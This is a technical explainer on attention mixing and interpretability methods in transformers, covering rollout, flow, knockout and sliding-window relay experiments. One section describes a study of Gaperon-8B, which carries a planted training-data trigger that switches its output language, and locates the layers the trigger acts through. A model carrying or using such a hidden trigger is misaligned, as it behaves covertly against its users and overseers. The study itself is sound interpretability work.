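Positions with a masked token mix more than average in the middle and later layers, at 19–30%, because the model can fill them in only from context. In BERT-base, common words also take in more context than rare ones, which agrees with the small shares that Brunner and colleagues found for determiners and prepositions. In smaller BERT models, though, the relationship with word frequency disappeared or reversed.

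Kobayashi and colleagues offer two explanations, besides normalisation, for why attention contributes so little when its weights are so large. First, heads tend to put large weights on positions whose transformed value vectors are short. Second, the value and output matrices shrink a typical vector, to 0.88 of its length on average in BERT-base. The second explanation can't be general, because RoBERTa-base has an even lower mixing ratio than BERT-base, although its value and output matrices lengthen a typical vector by a factor of 1.30.

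### Small changes add up

The two sets of BERT measurements are consistent: a position can keep about four fifths of its content at each layer even though only about a tenth of its final representation comes from its own input token. In the mixing ratio, everything a position held at the layer below counts as its own, including context it picked up earlier, so what it preserves at layer 8 is already a mixture.

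Brunner and colleagues measured a token's median share as 30.6% after one layer, 14.4% after six and 10.7% after 12. As an illustration of compounding, a token that kept 82% of its share at each layer would have 82% after one layer, 30% after six and about 9% (0.82¹²) after 12. The two results after 12 layers are close partly by luck. Most of the disagreement is already present after the first layer, and compounding cannot explain it.

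Part of the difference between the two measures probably comes from how they add up context. Hidden Token Attribution adds the lengths of the tokens' individual contributions. The mixing ratio adds the context vectors first and then takes the length of the sum, which is shorter than the summed lengths whenever the vectors point in different directions. Suppose a position's own contribution has length 10 and 57 other contributions each have length 0.4, all at right angles to one another. Adding the lengths gives 32.8, so the position's own share is 30% and the context's share is 70%. Adding the 57 vectors first gives a vector of length 3, so the mixing ratio is 23%. Real context vectors are not all at right angles, so the effect would be smaller in BERT.

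The measures also cover different parts of the model. Gradients include the MLP and any change in the attention weights, which the mixing ratio leaves out. But Kobayashi and colleagues object that a gradient ignores the size of the input vector. Neither measure therefore gives a token's true share of a vector. Together, they support the view that a single layer changes a position modestly and a full stack of layers changes it a great deal.

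### Exact zeros over mixed vectors

Meister and colleagues tested whether predictions depend on only a few tokens when attention uses sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero. They compared sparsemax with softmax in small text classifiers for film reviews (IMDb and SST) and news topics (20News). Their transformer has two layers with one head each, and a final attention step combines the resulting vectors into a prediction.

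First they measured how widely influence on each internal vector was spread across the input tokens. They computed the normalised entropy of gradient shares pᵢ like those above, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n, which is 0 if one token has all the influence and 1 if all n tokens have equal influence. Then they ranked tokens by attention and by influence on the prediction, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

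| Transformer classifier | Weights | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the tokens' influence on internal vectors | softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| | sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Correlation of attention with the gradient influence of internal vectors | softmax | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| | sparsemax | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of attention with the gradient influence of input tokens | softmax | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
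| | sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of attention with the effect of removing input tokens | softmax | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| | sparsemax | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

Sparsemax reduced the entropies only slightly. For an input of 100 tokens, an entropy of 0.72 corresponds to about 28 tokens influencing each vector equally, and 0.46 to about 8. A zero weight removes one position's vector from the prediction, but the token at that position has also influenced many of the remaining vectors.

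On IMDb and 20News, sparse attention weights tracked the importance of internal vectors more closely than that of input tokens. Meister and colleagues suggest that training with sparse attention may encourage the model to spread information over more positions. However, this difference appears only when importance is measured with gradients. When the researchers instead removed vectors or tokens, the transformer's attention weights correlated weakly with the effect of removing either.

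They also varied the degree of sparsity continuously and found that influence on the prediction stayed spread across many input tokens at every setting. They conclude that it spreads further as sparsity increases, but the correlations they report are negative (−0.83, −0.41 and −0.81), which would mean the opposite. It is safer to conclude only that more sparsity did not isolate a few influential tokens. The models were tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

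### Evidence from current language models

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to the BERT recovery test in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. For each layer of several Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, they trained a linear probe to identify the token at a position from that layer's vector. This is harder than the BERT test because the probe must choose from the whole vocabulary instead of the tokens in one sentence pair.

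Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before dropping again near the end. The final drop may occur because a causal language model has to predict the next token, so its last layers need less information about the current one. In BERT, identifiability instead declined gradually with depth. A failed probe shows that the token's identity is no longer easy to read from the representation at its position, but the information may still be there, as the results on prompt recovery make clear.

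A token's identity appears to persist mainly through the residual stream. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trained probes to identify the dictionary form of a word in BERT and in newer language models. In the middle layers, probe accuracy was about 0.6–0.9 on the residual stream but only 0.2–0.4 on the attention output.

A position can come to represent more than its token, for example when the tokenizer splits a word into pieces. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that models join the pieces mainly in their early layers, and that a probe at the last piece's position can then predict whether the joining will succeed. Later layers could read the whole word at that position without attending to the first piece, even if changing the first piece would change the word.

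Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, describe three phases of mixing across the layers of models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. Attention spreads broadly in roughly the first fifth of the layers, though in some models this lasts for only one layer. In the middle layers, most heads attend mainly to a special token at the start of the text. These heads move little information because that token's value vectors are close to zero. In the last 15% of layers, attention becomes local and more selective. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports the same phases in a separately trained model.

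This account relies partly on a mixing score that measures how evenly a head spreads its attention, not how much information it moves. A previous-token head scores close to zero but still copies information between positions. The finding that the middle layers mix less is therefore more convincing for heads that attend to the start token than for heads that concentrate their attention on other tokens.

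Such heads are common in large models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 78% in the 405B version give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. They argue that this attention to the first token keeps positions from mixing too much. When they replaced one word in Gemma 7B's input with a near-synonym, such as "greatest" with "best", the change spread much further to other positions if the start token had been removed.

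Removing the start token also damages a model that was always trained with one, which confounds the comparison. In a small model that Barbero and colleagues trained, removal raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may come from such damage rather than from the start token no longer limiting mixing.

These heads also make small weights harder to interpret. When the first token receives 80% of a head's attention, the other tokens share the remaining 20%, so weights near zero are normal. Because the start token's value vector is so short, a weight of 0.01 on an ordinary word may move as much information as a weight of 0.8 on the start token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first position never mixes with other tokens, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to them. A weight on that position therefore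 always refers to its own token, but it is usually the least informative weight in the row.

### Large weights and zero weights as evidence

Mixing makes attention to a position a less reliable sign of attention to the token there, but still a useful one. The two are the same at the first layer, and even in BERT's last two layers, the position's own token was the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions. So if a head gives a large weight to the position of "key", and the value vector there is not unusually short, the token "key" is a reasonable first guess at what the head is using. The guess is better in early layers, and better for a noun than for "the".

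A zero weight is much weaker evidence, because its effect depends on what all the other positions contain. Suppose that late in the network the readout position spreads its attention evenly over 58 positions, and that 11% of each position's vector comes from its own token and the rest comes equally from the other 57. Each token then supplies 1.72% of the readout position's input. If the weight on one token's position drops to zero and the other weights grow to compensate, that token still supplies 1.56%, a drop of less than a tenth.

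The result would be different if the readout position attended to only one or two positions far from the token. Context in BERT is mostly local, so the vectors at those positions would probably contain little information from the token, and a zero weight would then be fair evidence that the token contributed little through that layer. The calculation also assumes that gradient shares add up from layer to layer, which is only roughly true. A direct test is to set the weights to zero in a working model and see whether the output changes.

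## Experiments that cut off direct attention to a token

Experimenters can make direct attention to a token exactly zero in two main ways. They can restrict every layer to a window of recent positions and place the token outside it, or block chosen attention connections in an ordinary model. If the output still depends on the token, its information must have reached the output indirectly.

### How far stacked windows can reach

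The maximum reach of L(W − 1) positions mentioned earlier, for L layers with a window of W, follows from adding up the layers. Let R(l) be the greatest distance back from which a token can affect a position's vector after l layers. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token, so R(0) = 0. At each layer, the oldest position in the window is W − 1 steps back, and its vector may already depend on tokens R(l) steps further back. This gives

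R(l + 1) = R(l) + (W − 1), and so R(L) = L(W − 1).

DeLise and Cromelin derive the limit this way. With 32 layers and a window of 512, the limit is 32 × 511 = 16,352 positions, although the readout position can directly read only the 511 positions before it. In *LT2*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar induction for looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. Each extra pass through a window layer adds about one window to the reach.

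### A secret code outside the window

To test whether trained models use these long paths, DeLise and Cromelin hid a code in a prompt and asked for it after the code had left the window. They tested Qwen2.5 (0.5B and 3B), Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer 30B without training them for the task.

When a language model processes text token by token, it usually stores the keys and values of past positions in a cache to avoid recomputing them. DeLise and Cromelin limited this cache to W = 512 positions at every layer of Muse Glimmer, including its full-attention layers, and dropped the oldest position each time a new one came in. The model computed the remaining keys and values while earlier tokens were still available, so they may hold information about tokens that have since been dropped.

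The researchers compared this rolling cache with two other conditions. In one, the model received only the last 512 tokens and computed everything from scratch, which removed all information from earlier text. In the other, it received the full prompt with its normal attention.

A typical prompt began "The secret code is: ER", continued with filler about trees, roads and weather, and ended by asking for the code. The researchers scored four possible answers, which the prompt did not list as options, and counted a trial as correct if the right one got the highest score. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. They ran 100 trials for each model, condition and distance.

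They describe the distance by an offset. At offset 0, the code is the first of the last 512 tokens, and at +1 it comes just before them. The readout position can still attend to the code at +1, because the model drops the oldest position only after processing the new token. While the model processes the final token, the cache holds the 512 positions before it, and the code is the oldest. At +2, the code has already left the cache, so the readout position gives it zero attention in every head of every layer.

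At +1, all five models were 100% accurate with the rolling cache, compared with an average of 24.4% when they received only the last 512 tokens. From +2 on, the models differed widely. A second version of the test used a longer introduction, "The secret code is defined by the following identifier:", and went up to +10.

| Model, with rolling cache | Short introduction, +2 | Long introduction, +2 | Long introduction, +10 |
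|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | near 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | near 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

With 100 trials, the score from random guessing has a standard error of about 4 points, so the smaller Qwen model's result may be due to chance. Llama, Mistral and Muse Glimmer clearly recovered a token that the readout position could not attend to. The information must have come from the stored keys and values of positions after that token.

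The relay at +2 could be very short, however, because the second-to-last token could still attend directly to the code and the readout position could then attend to that token. The closing question is about ten tokens long, so at small offsets most of its tokens could attend directly to the code. At +10, direct access ended roughly where the question began, so Mistral's 89% at that offset is better evidence than its 97% at +2 that positions before the question had stored the code.

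The long introduction also tests the influence of the words that define the code. At offset 0, the code is inside the last 512 tokens but its definition is not. Models that received only those tokens averaged 40.2%, while the rolling cache gave 95.8%. The vectors stored at the code's position apparently contained the information that this token was the secret.

### Separating the definition from the code

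In a third experiment, DeLise and Cromelin put 32 to 1,024 filler tokens between the definition and the code. The definition was an instruction near the start that the secret would be the value following a certain marker. The marker and the code came after this filler and were followed by more. In some trials the code was still in the cache at the end, and in others it was 32 to 256 tokens outside the final window.

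| Code at the end of the prompt | Gap between instruction and code | Accuracy with the rolling cache |
|---|---|---|
| In the cache | 32–256 tokens | Strong for every model except Qwen 3B |
| In the cache | 512–1,024 tokens | High for Mistral and Muse Glimmer, lower for the others |
| Dropped | 32–256 tokens | Muse Glimmer 95.4%, Mistral 54.2% |
| Dropped | 512–1,024 tokens | Muse Glimmer 62.9%, Mistral 39.9%, the others near 25% |

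In the cases where the code had been dropped, it was already out of reach when the question began, so no question token could attend to it directly. Positions in the filler must have carried the information. This is the study's strongest evidence that information can be relayed through other positions.

In the last row, the instruction had also left the cache by the time the model reached the code. Muse Glimmer's 62.9% suggests that information from the instruction survived too, but the model could have guessed that a marked value among plain filler was the secret. The 40.2% above shows that models can do somewhat better than chance without a definition. The evidence that the instruction survived is therefore weaker than the evidence for the code.

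These results are all behavioural, so they do not identify which positions or heads carried the code. Because the model only had to pick the code from four options, a faint trace of it may have been enough. A wrong answer is also weak evidence that the information was lost, because a stored vector may contain information that the model cannot use to answer this question.

The two models that performed best, Mistral and Muse Glimmer, are also the only two whose published designs include sliding windows. Training with windows may have taught them to pass information forward. But the five models also differ in size, training data and numerical precision, and DeLise and Cromelin say that a fair test would require training matched models with and without windows. It is not known how well the relay works on ordinary dialogue or with other cache sizes.

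### How much of the reach is useful

Guangxuan Xiao argued in 2025 that stacked sliding windows have a much shorter effective reach than L(W − 1). MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* summarises the claim as an effective reach proportional to W, regardless of depth. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger et al., 2026) cites Xiao for the weaker claim that reach grows more slowly than the number of layers and is biased towards recent tokens.

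The derivation in the blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) assumes that every position spreads its attention evenly over its window. Without residual connections, each layer then moves information forward by 0 to W − 1 positions, with each distance equally likely. After many layers, the total distance is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.29W√L. The post gives twice this, 0.58W√L, as the effective reach.

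This step fails because the standard deviation measures how much the distances vary around their average. The average is L(W − 1)/2, which grows in proportion to depth. With 10 layers and a window of 100, the average distance is 495 positions and the standard deviation is 91, so most of the influence comes from tokens about 310 to 680 positions back. The post's formula gives a reach of 183 positions.

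The argument improves when it includes residual connections. Suppose each layer outputs α times the old vector plus (1 − α) times the window average, with α at least 0.9. Information from d positions back needs at least d/W attention steps, and each step multiplies it by 1 − α, so the post bounds its influence by a constant times (1 − α)^(d/W). Regardless of the number of layers, this bound falls to 1% of its starting value at a distance of about 2W if α is 0.9 and about 1.5W if α is 0.95.

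But the bound leaves out the number of paths. The attention steps can happen at any layer, so two steps in a 32-layer model can be arranged in 496 ways. Adding up all the paths for 32 layers and α = 0.9 gives an average distance of 1.6W. About 31% of the influence comes from more than two windows back, and about 2% from more than four. In this model, doubling the number of layers doubles the average distance.

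The broader conclusion still holds, since an average of 1.6W is only a twentieth of the nominal 32W, but it depends heavily on assuming that heads spread their attention evenly. A head that concentrates on the position that holds the needed information loses much less at each step, and the secret-code results for Muse Glimmer would be hard to explain if heads never did this.

In retrieval tests, too, a model's useful reach is much shorter than its possible reach. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, let each position in Llama 3.1 8B attend only to the first four tokens and the 124 most recent ones, then asked the model to retrieve a fact hidden in a longer text. In three versions of the task, accuracy was 35%, 100% and 99.8% for texts of about 500 tokens, but only 13%, 9% and 17% for texts of about 4,000.

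Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so under this restriction information can travel up to 32 × 123 = 3,936 positions, nearly the full length of the longest texts. The paths existed, but the model seldom retrieved the fact through them. The near-perfect scores on the shorter texts suggest some relaying, since the readout position could attend directly to only about a quarter of the text.

The drop in score also depends on the task. With a total window of 64, the same model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 50.8% to 2.7%. With a window of 512, it was 49.2%. Its average on six mostly multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 72.5% to 71.8% with the window of 64. A high score on such benchmarks is weak evidence of a relay, because the model may not need the text outside the window to answer.

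Llama was not trained with these windows. Deng and colleagues trained looped models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, some with only window attention and some with full attention. The window model had a perplexity of 10.42, against 9.87 with full attention (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). It averaged 57.2% on eight benchmarks, against 59.3%. Training with windows from the start therefore made results only slightly worse on these measures, though most of the benchmarks use short questions and do not test long relays.

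### Blocking attention at chosen layers

Attention knockout is more selective than a sliding window. The experimenter chooses two positions and a set of layers, then blocks the first position from attending to the second in those layers, in the same way that a causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. The rest of the model keeps running.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues intervened on attention weights in this way to trace how a language model recalls a fact (*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, 2023). They described a three-stage process, which later studies of model circuits have used as a template.

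What a knockout can establish depends on which connections it removes. For a token K and a readout position R:

| Blocked attention | Routes from K that may remain |
|---|---|
| R to K at one layer | R reads K at another layer, or reads a position that has read K |
| R to K at every layer | R reads a position that has read K |
| Every other position to K, from some layer up | Another position, or R itself, read K at a lower layer |
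| Every other position to K at every layer | None |

If blocking R's attention to K at one layer leaves the output unchanged, the output did not depend on that connection while all the others were intact, but K may still be essential. For example, suppose R attends to K at layer 2 and again at layer 5, and either connection is enough to produce the answer. Blocking either one alone changes nothing, but blocking both removes the answer. A null result at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that K has no influence, and null results from blocking several layers one at a time are not much stronger.

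Blocking attention cumulatively across layers gives more information. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) does this with Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer language model whose developers planted a trigger in its training data. The trigger is a sequence of three specific Latin words (nine tokens) that makes the model switch from English to French. It comes at the end of the prompt, so its last token is at the readout position.

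The researchers subtracted the model's average score for a set of English tokens from its average score for a set of French ones. The median difference was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. They then set the stored keys and values at the trigger positions to zero in chosen layers, so that no position could read anything from the trigger positions in those layers.

Kulumba and colleagues found that blocking attention only in the late layers had no effect. As they extended the block downward, the preference for French weakened gradually until layer 17. When the block began at layer 0, the lowest layer, the model strongly preferred English no matter how many layers they added. Among individual layers, 0 and 17 mattered most.

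A second experiment helps explain why late blocking had no effect. Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the trigger's embeddings, then restored the readout position's original vector at one layer. Restoring it at the lowest layers brought back little of the preference for French. Recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5, which suggests heads between layers 3 and 7 copy the trigger's information into the readout position. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect.

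From then on, the readout position's residual stream carried the information. At layer 28 and above, corrupting the vectors at the first eight trigger positions, even all at once, made almost no difference. Corrupting the ninth, at the readout position, removed the preference for French. An experimenter who tested only these layers would wrongly conclude that the first eight tokens did not matter.

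The role of layer 17 is unclear. If the readout position has the trigger's information by layer 7, blocking the trigger positions ten layers later should do little. Kulumba and colleagues also removed layer 17's attention output, but this did not reduce the trigger's effect enough to explain the result. One possible cause is that the readout position is itself a trigger position, so a block covering all nine positions would also have stopped it from reading its own stored vector.

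Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose saving computation by hiding early tokens from later layers (*Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference*). Their method starts halfway up the model and hides a growing share of the text, up to about 30% near the top, but always keeps the first few tokens visible. They reason that lower layers have already carried the content of early tokens forward. Part of their case is that late layers give early tokens little attention, but this would also happen if those tokens were irrelevant to the output. Knockout can distinguish the two explanations, because blocking attention to early tokens in the lower layers changes the output only if those layers carry relevant content forward.

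### Side effects of a forced zero

Removing one attention weight changes all the others in the same head. Suppose a head gives position K a weight a and produces the output o, and let v be K's value vector. After a knockout, the softmax divides every remaining weight by 1 − a, so that they again add up to 1. The output changes by

a(o − v) / (1 − a).

For a weight of 0.01, the change is about 1% of the difference between o and v. For a weight of 0.8, which the first token receives in many heads, the change is four times that difference, and the weights on all other tokens become five times as large. Blocking the first token can therefore disrupt the head severely. The resulting vectors may be unlike any that occurred in training, so a changed output may reflect this general disruption instead of missing information.

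Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues report that sliding windows cause a catastrophic drop in performance once the first tokens fall outside them, and that keeping four of these tokens visible prevents this. The rolling cache in the secret-code experiments did not keep them, which may have made Llama and the Qwen models look worse at relaying information than they are. It can't fully explain their results, because four of the five models still did well in the easiest part of the third experiment, more than a hundred tokens after losing the first ones.

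Setting keys and values to zero has a different side effect. A zero key gives a score of 0, which still produces a positive attention weight. If a head's scores are 2, 1 and −5, replacing the third key with zeros raises its weight from 0.0007 to 0.09. The zero value adds nothing to the output, but the position now takes attention away from the others. This kind of disturbance could explain some of the strong preference for English that Kulumba and colleagues found when they blocked layer 0.

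In their other experiments, they did measure how much the choice of corruption matters. Replacing the trigger's embeddings with random noise produced garbled text in 6 of 10 test cases, so they repeated the main measurements with common English words instead. At layer 3, restoring the readout position's vector recovered 1% of the trigger's effect with noise but 47% with words. They attribute the difference to the noise giving heads in the next few layers meaningless input. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the results of the two methods differed by no more than about 3 percentage points.

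Damage from forcing attention to zero can explain a model's failure, but it can hardly explain a correct answer. Mistral's correct answers at +10 are therefore stronger evidence for an indirect path than Qwen's failures are against one. However, the intervention shifts attention to other positions, so a model that answers correctly may be using a path that contributes little in an undisturbed run.

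### Reading the content of a head's output

Another method is to examine what a head's output contains without changing the attention weights. Huang and colleagues search for other inputs that produce nearly the same internal vector. The vector holds the information these inputs share and has mostly lost the details that vary among them.

Their method, InversionView, trains a second network to generate possible inputs from a vector. The researchers run each candidate through the original model and, in the counting and addition experiments below, keep it if its vector differs from the first vector by no more than 10% of the first vector's length. This check prevents false matches, but it cannot reveal matching inputs that the generator failed to produce. If some are missing, the vector would appear to hold more information than it does.

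The two-layer counting model described earlier takes as input a string of letters, a separator, one target letter and a colon. In the second layer, the colon, which is the readout position, attends almost entirely to the target letter instead of its earlier occurrences in the string. The model still gets the count right 99.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues took an input in which "g" occurred three times and looked for other inputs that gave a similar head output at the colon. The matches had different target letters, such as "c" or "m", but the same count. The head's output had kept the number of earlier occurrences and lost most of the identity of the letter it was attending to. From an attention map, a reader would expect the output to carry mostly the letter's identity and little about the count.

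To test whether the model uses the information found in the vector, the researchers also replaced head outputs with those from a run in which one letter before the separator was different. Replacing either the first-layer output at the target letter or the second-layer output at the colon produced the whole change in the prediction, and then replacing the other added nothing. This is what one would expect from a single chain in which first-layer attention brings the count to the target letter and second-layer attention then carries it to the colon.

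The researchers found a similar dependence in a two-layer model that adds three-digit numbers. When the model predicts the first digit of the answer, three first-layer heads at the equals sign collect the hundreds digits, and a fourth collects the tens digits for the carry. One second-layer head at the equals sign also outputs information about the hundreds digits. Replacing this head's output changed the prediction, but replacing it had no further effect once the researchers had replaced the first-layer outputs. The digit information that mattered in the head's output had therefore come from what the first layer had already stored at the equals sign, so you could not tell from the head's attention weights on the digits where it got that information.

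These replacement vectors come from real runs, so they are less likely to damage the model than forced zeros. But the attention weights on the earlier letters are only close to zero, so the counting result doesn't rule out a small direct contribution as strictly as a window or a knockout would. The 10% threshold also means that information counts as absent if it changes the vector by less than that. Huang and colleagues checked whole routes in the two small models, but in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, they examined only a small set of heads in the upper layers.

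## Tracing influence with attention rollout and attention flow

Window and knockout experiments need extra runs, and their results cover only the connections they remove. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, that score every token using the attention weights from a single run. Both methods use the layered graph described earlier but combine the weights on its edges differently.

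### How to compute rollout

1. At each layer, average the attention matrices of all the heads into one matrix A.
2. Mix A with the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection: Â = 0.5A + 0.5I.
3. Multiply the mixed matrices from the first layer up, placing each new layer on the left: Âᴸ ⋯ Â²Â¹, where the superscripts number the layers.
4. Read the readout position's row. Its entries are the tokens' scores, and they add up to 1.

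Each row of I + A adds up to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema multiply by one half in step 2 to make each row add up to 1. They did not choose one half by measuring how much attention contributes.

Some models average all the final vectors instead of reading from a single position. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, study such a model and score each input by its column sum, which gives the same ranking as averaging the rows. To summarise a dataset, they compute rollout for each input and average the results. Averaging the attention matrices first would give a different result, because an average of products is not the product of the averages.

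In the earlier example, where R relays K's information through M, step 2 produces these weights:

| Layer and reading position | Weight on K | Weight on M | Weight on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, K | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, M | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Layer 1, R | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Layer 2, R | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The readout row of the product is then

K: 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18

M: 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.4075

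R: 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.4125

K gets a rollout score of 0.18 even though R gives it zero direct attention at both layers. The rollout scores equal the coefficients of the final vector worked out earlier (0.72, 1.63 and 1.65) divided by 4. Rollout is therefore exact in this simplified model, where attention moves the vectors themselves.

### Rollout as a random walk

As in path expansion, each product in these sums corresponds to one path, and a token's score is the sum of the products for its paths. K has one path, which goes through M, and M's token has two.

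The same numbers describe a random walk from the output back to the input. The walk starts at R, above the top layer. At each layer, it stays put with probability one half. Otherwise it picks a position at random, possibly its current one, using the attention weights as probabilities. A token's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends there. To reach K, the walk must go from R to M, with probability 0.45, and then from M to K, with probability 0.4.

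Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, formally treats rollout as a Markov chain whose probabilities change from layer to layer. A Markov chain is a walk in which each step depends only on the current position. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, interpret rollout's other operations in the same terms. Adding the identity matrix slows the walk, and averaging the heads amounts to choosing one at random at each step.

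Some analyses drop special tokens such as CLS and rescale the remaining weights. Rola points out that this creates a different chain, whose results need not apply to the original one.

In a causal language model, the walk can only stay in place or move to an earlier position, so it can never leave the first position. Rollout is therefore biased towards early tokens, even if they contribute no more than others. Abnar and Zuidema, who tested only encoders, expected this bias in both rollout and attention flow and recommended correcting for the number of positions each position can attend to.

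### How to compute flow

Attention flow uses the same mixed weights but treats each one as the capacity of a pipe. To score a token, one finds the largest amount that could flow from the readout position at the top of the graph to that token at the bottom, under two rules:

- Capacity: the flow along an edge cannot exceed the edge's weight.
- Conservation: at every node except the start and the end, the flow in equals the flow out.

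The flow into each intermediate node equals the flow out, so a single path carries the same amount along its whole length, limited by its lowest-capacity edge. If two paths share an edge, their combined flow can't exceed that edge's capacity, so adding up the smallest capacity on each path can overestimate the total flow.

A standard algorithm finds a path with spare capacity, sends as much flow along it as the edge with the least spare capacity allows, and repeats. It can also reroute flow it has already sent if that makes room for more. When no path has spare capacity left, the flow is at its maximum.

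In the example, K's only path has capacities of 0.45 and 0.40, so at most 0.40 can reach K. M's token has two paths that share no edge. The one through position M carries min(0.45, 0.60) = 0.45, and the one through position R carries min(0.55, 0.25) = 0.25, for a total of 0.70. R's only path carries min(0.55, 0.75) = 0.55.

| Token | Rollout | Flow | Flow as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
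| K | 0.18 | 0.40 | 24% |
| M | 0.4075 | 0.70 | 42% |
| R | 0.4125 | 0.55 | 33% |

Flow is calculated separately for each of the three tokens, with the whole network's capacity available each time, so the scores need not add up to 1. R ranks just ahead of M under rollout but well behind it under flow. Rollout splits the 0.45 that R reads from position M into 0.27 for M's token and 0.18 for K's. Flow counts all 0.45 toward M's token and, in a separate calculation, counts 0.40 of the same 0.45 toward K's.

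The two methods can also disagree about trained models. Abnar and Zuidema gave BERT the sentence "Mary convinced John of … love" with the pronoun hidden. They compared the weights each method assigned to the two names with the pronoun BERT predicted, and only the weights from flow were consistent with the prediction.

### Why flow spreads credit and rollout concentrates it

After one layer the two methods give the same scores, because every path is a single edge. Their scores diverge as paths get longer. Suppose two tokens each have one path through six layers, and every edge has a weight of 0.6 on the first path and 0.3 on the second. Rollout gives the tokens scores of 0.047 and 0.0007, a ratio of 64 to 1. Flow gives them 0.6 and 0.3, a ratio of 2 to 1 regardless of depth.

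Flow can also produce ties. If R attends to a position with weight 0.2, and that position attends to two tokens with weights 0.5 and 0.3, the first edge limits both paths, so each token gets 0.2. Rollout gives them 0.10 and 0.06. Abnar and Zuidema therefore recommend flow for identifying a set of important tokens, but warn that it does not distinguish sharply between tokens within the set. They consider this an advantage because rollout's strict proportions depend on simplifying assumptions. Flow also agreed somewhat better with their ablations.

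A token's flow score is never lower than its rollout score, because rollout is a valid flow. Suppose R sends out one unit, and every position divides what it receives in proportion to its weights. No position can receive more than one unit, so no edge carries more than its capacity. This flow delivers 0.18 to K, so the maximum flow to K is at least 0.18.

The two methods therefore also agree on which tokens score exactly zero. A token gets a zero only if every path to it contains a zero weight, which under an ordinary softmax happens only if the mask blocks every path. This assumes exact arithmetic, since a computer may round a tiny product down to zero. Either method would therefore correct the most basic mistake, which is to assume that zero attention at one layer means zero influence. This doesn't show that the positive scores are the right size.

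### What the methods cost

Abnar and Zuidema give running times of O(dn²) for rollout and O(d²n⁴) for flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. The rollout figure is too low for computing the full matrix, which takes O(dn³) time because multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way requires n³ multiplications.

The stated figure is correct for the readout row alone. Starting with that row at the top layer and multiplying it by each lower matrix in turn takes n² multiplications per layer for n tokens. With 12 layers and 512 tokens, this comes to about 3 million multiplications, compared with about 1.5 billion for multiplying the full matrices.

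The graph for attention flow has about dn nodes and dn² edges. Some maximum-flow algorithms take time proportional to the product of these two numbers, which is d²n³ for one input token and d²n⁴ for all n tokens. The stated cost therefore fits computing the scores of all input tokens for one readout position.

In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) list newer algorithms whose running time grows almost linearly with the number of edges, though they note that long inputs still require a lot of computation. On a ten-word sentence, rollout took 0.15 seconds and their own version of flow took 2.3 seconds. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) suggest shrinking the graph by skipping or averaging layers and by merging neighbouring tokens, though this loses some accuracy.

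### The assumptions behind the scores

Rollout and flow share these assumptions:

- An attention weight measures how much a position contributes. The length of the value vector and the effect of the value and output matrices do not matter.
- MLPs and normalisation leave each token's share of a vector unchanged.
- One can average the heads, as if every head could use whatever any head below it wrote. Erel and colleagues consider averaging reasonable if the heads' matrices are not very different.
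- Attention and the residual connection contribute equally at every layer and position. Ferrando and colleagues call this a drawback of rollout, and Rola notes that the image model DINOv2 multiplies each sublayer's output by learned factors, so the true proportion is not literally one half.
- The attention weights stay fixed, so a token has no influence through the queries and keys that determine where later layers attend.
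- Contributions never cancel, because no weight is negative.

Rollout also assumes that every reader of a position receives the same mixture of tokens, which is the Markov property of the random walk. In a real model, two heads that read position M may use different dimensions of its vector, so one might read mostly K's information and the other none of it. Flow drops the assumption of fixed proportions but assumes that one token's information can fill an edge up to its capacity, however little of the vector comes from that token. In the example, K accounts for only 40% of the mixed weight at position M, yet flow allows it to supply 0.40 of the 0.45 that R reads from M.

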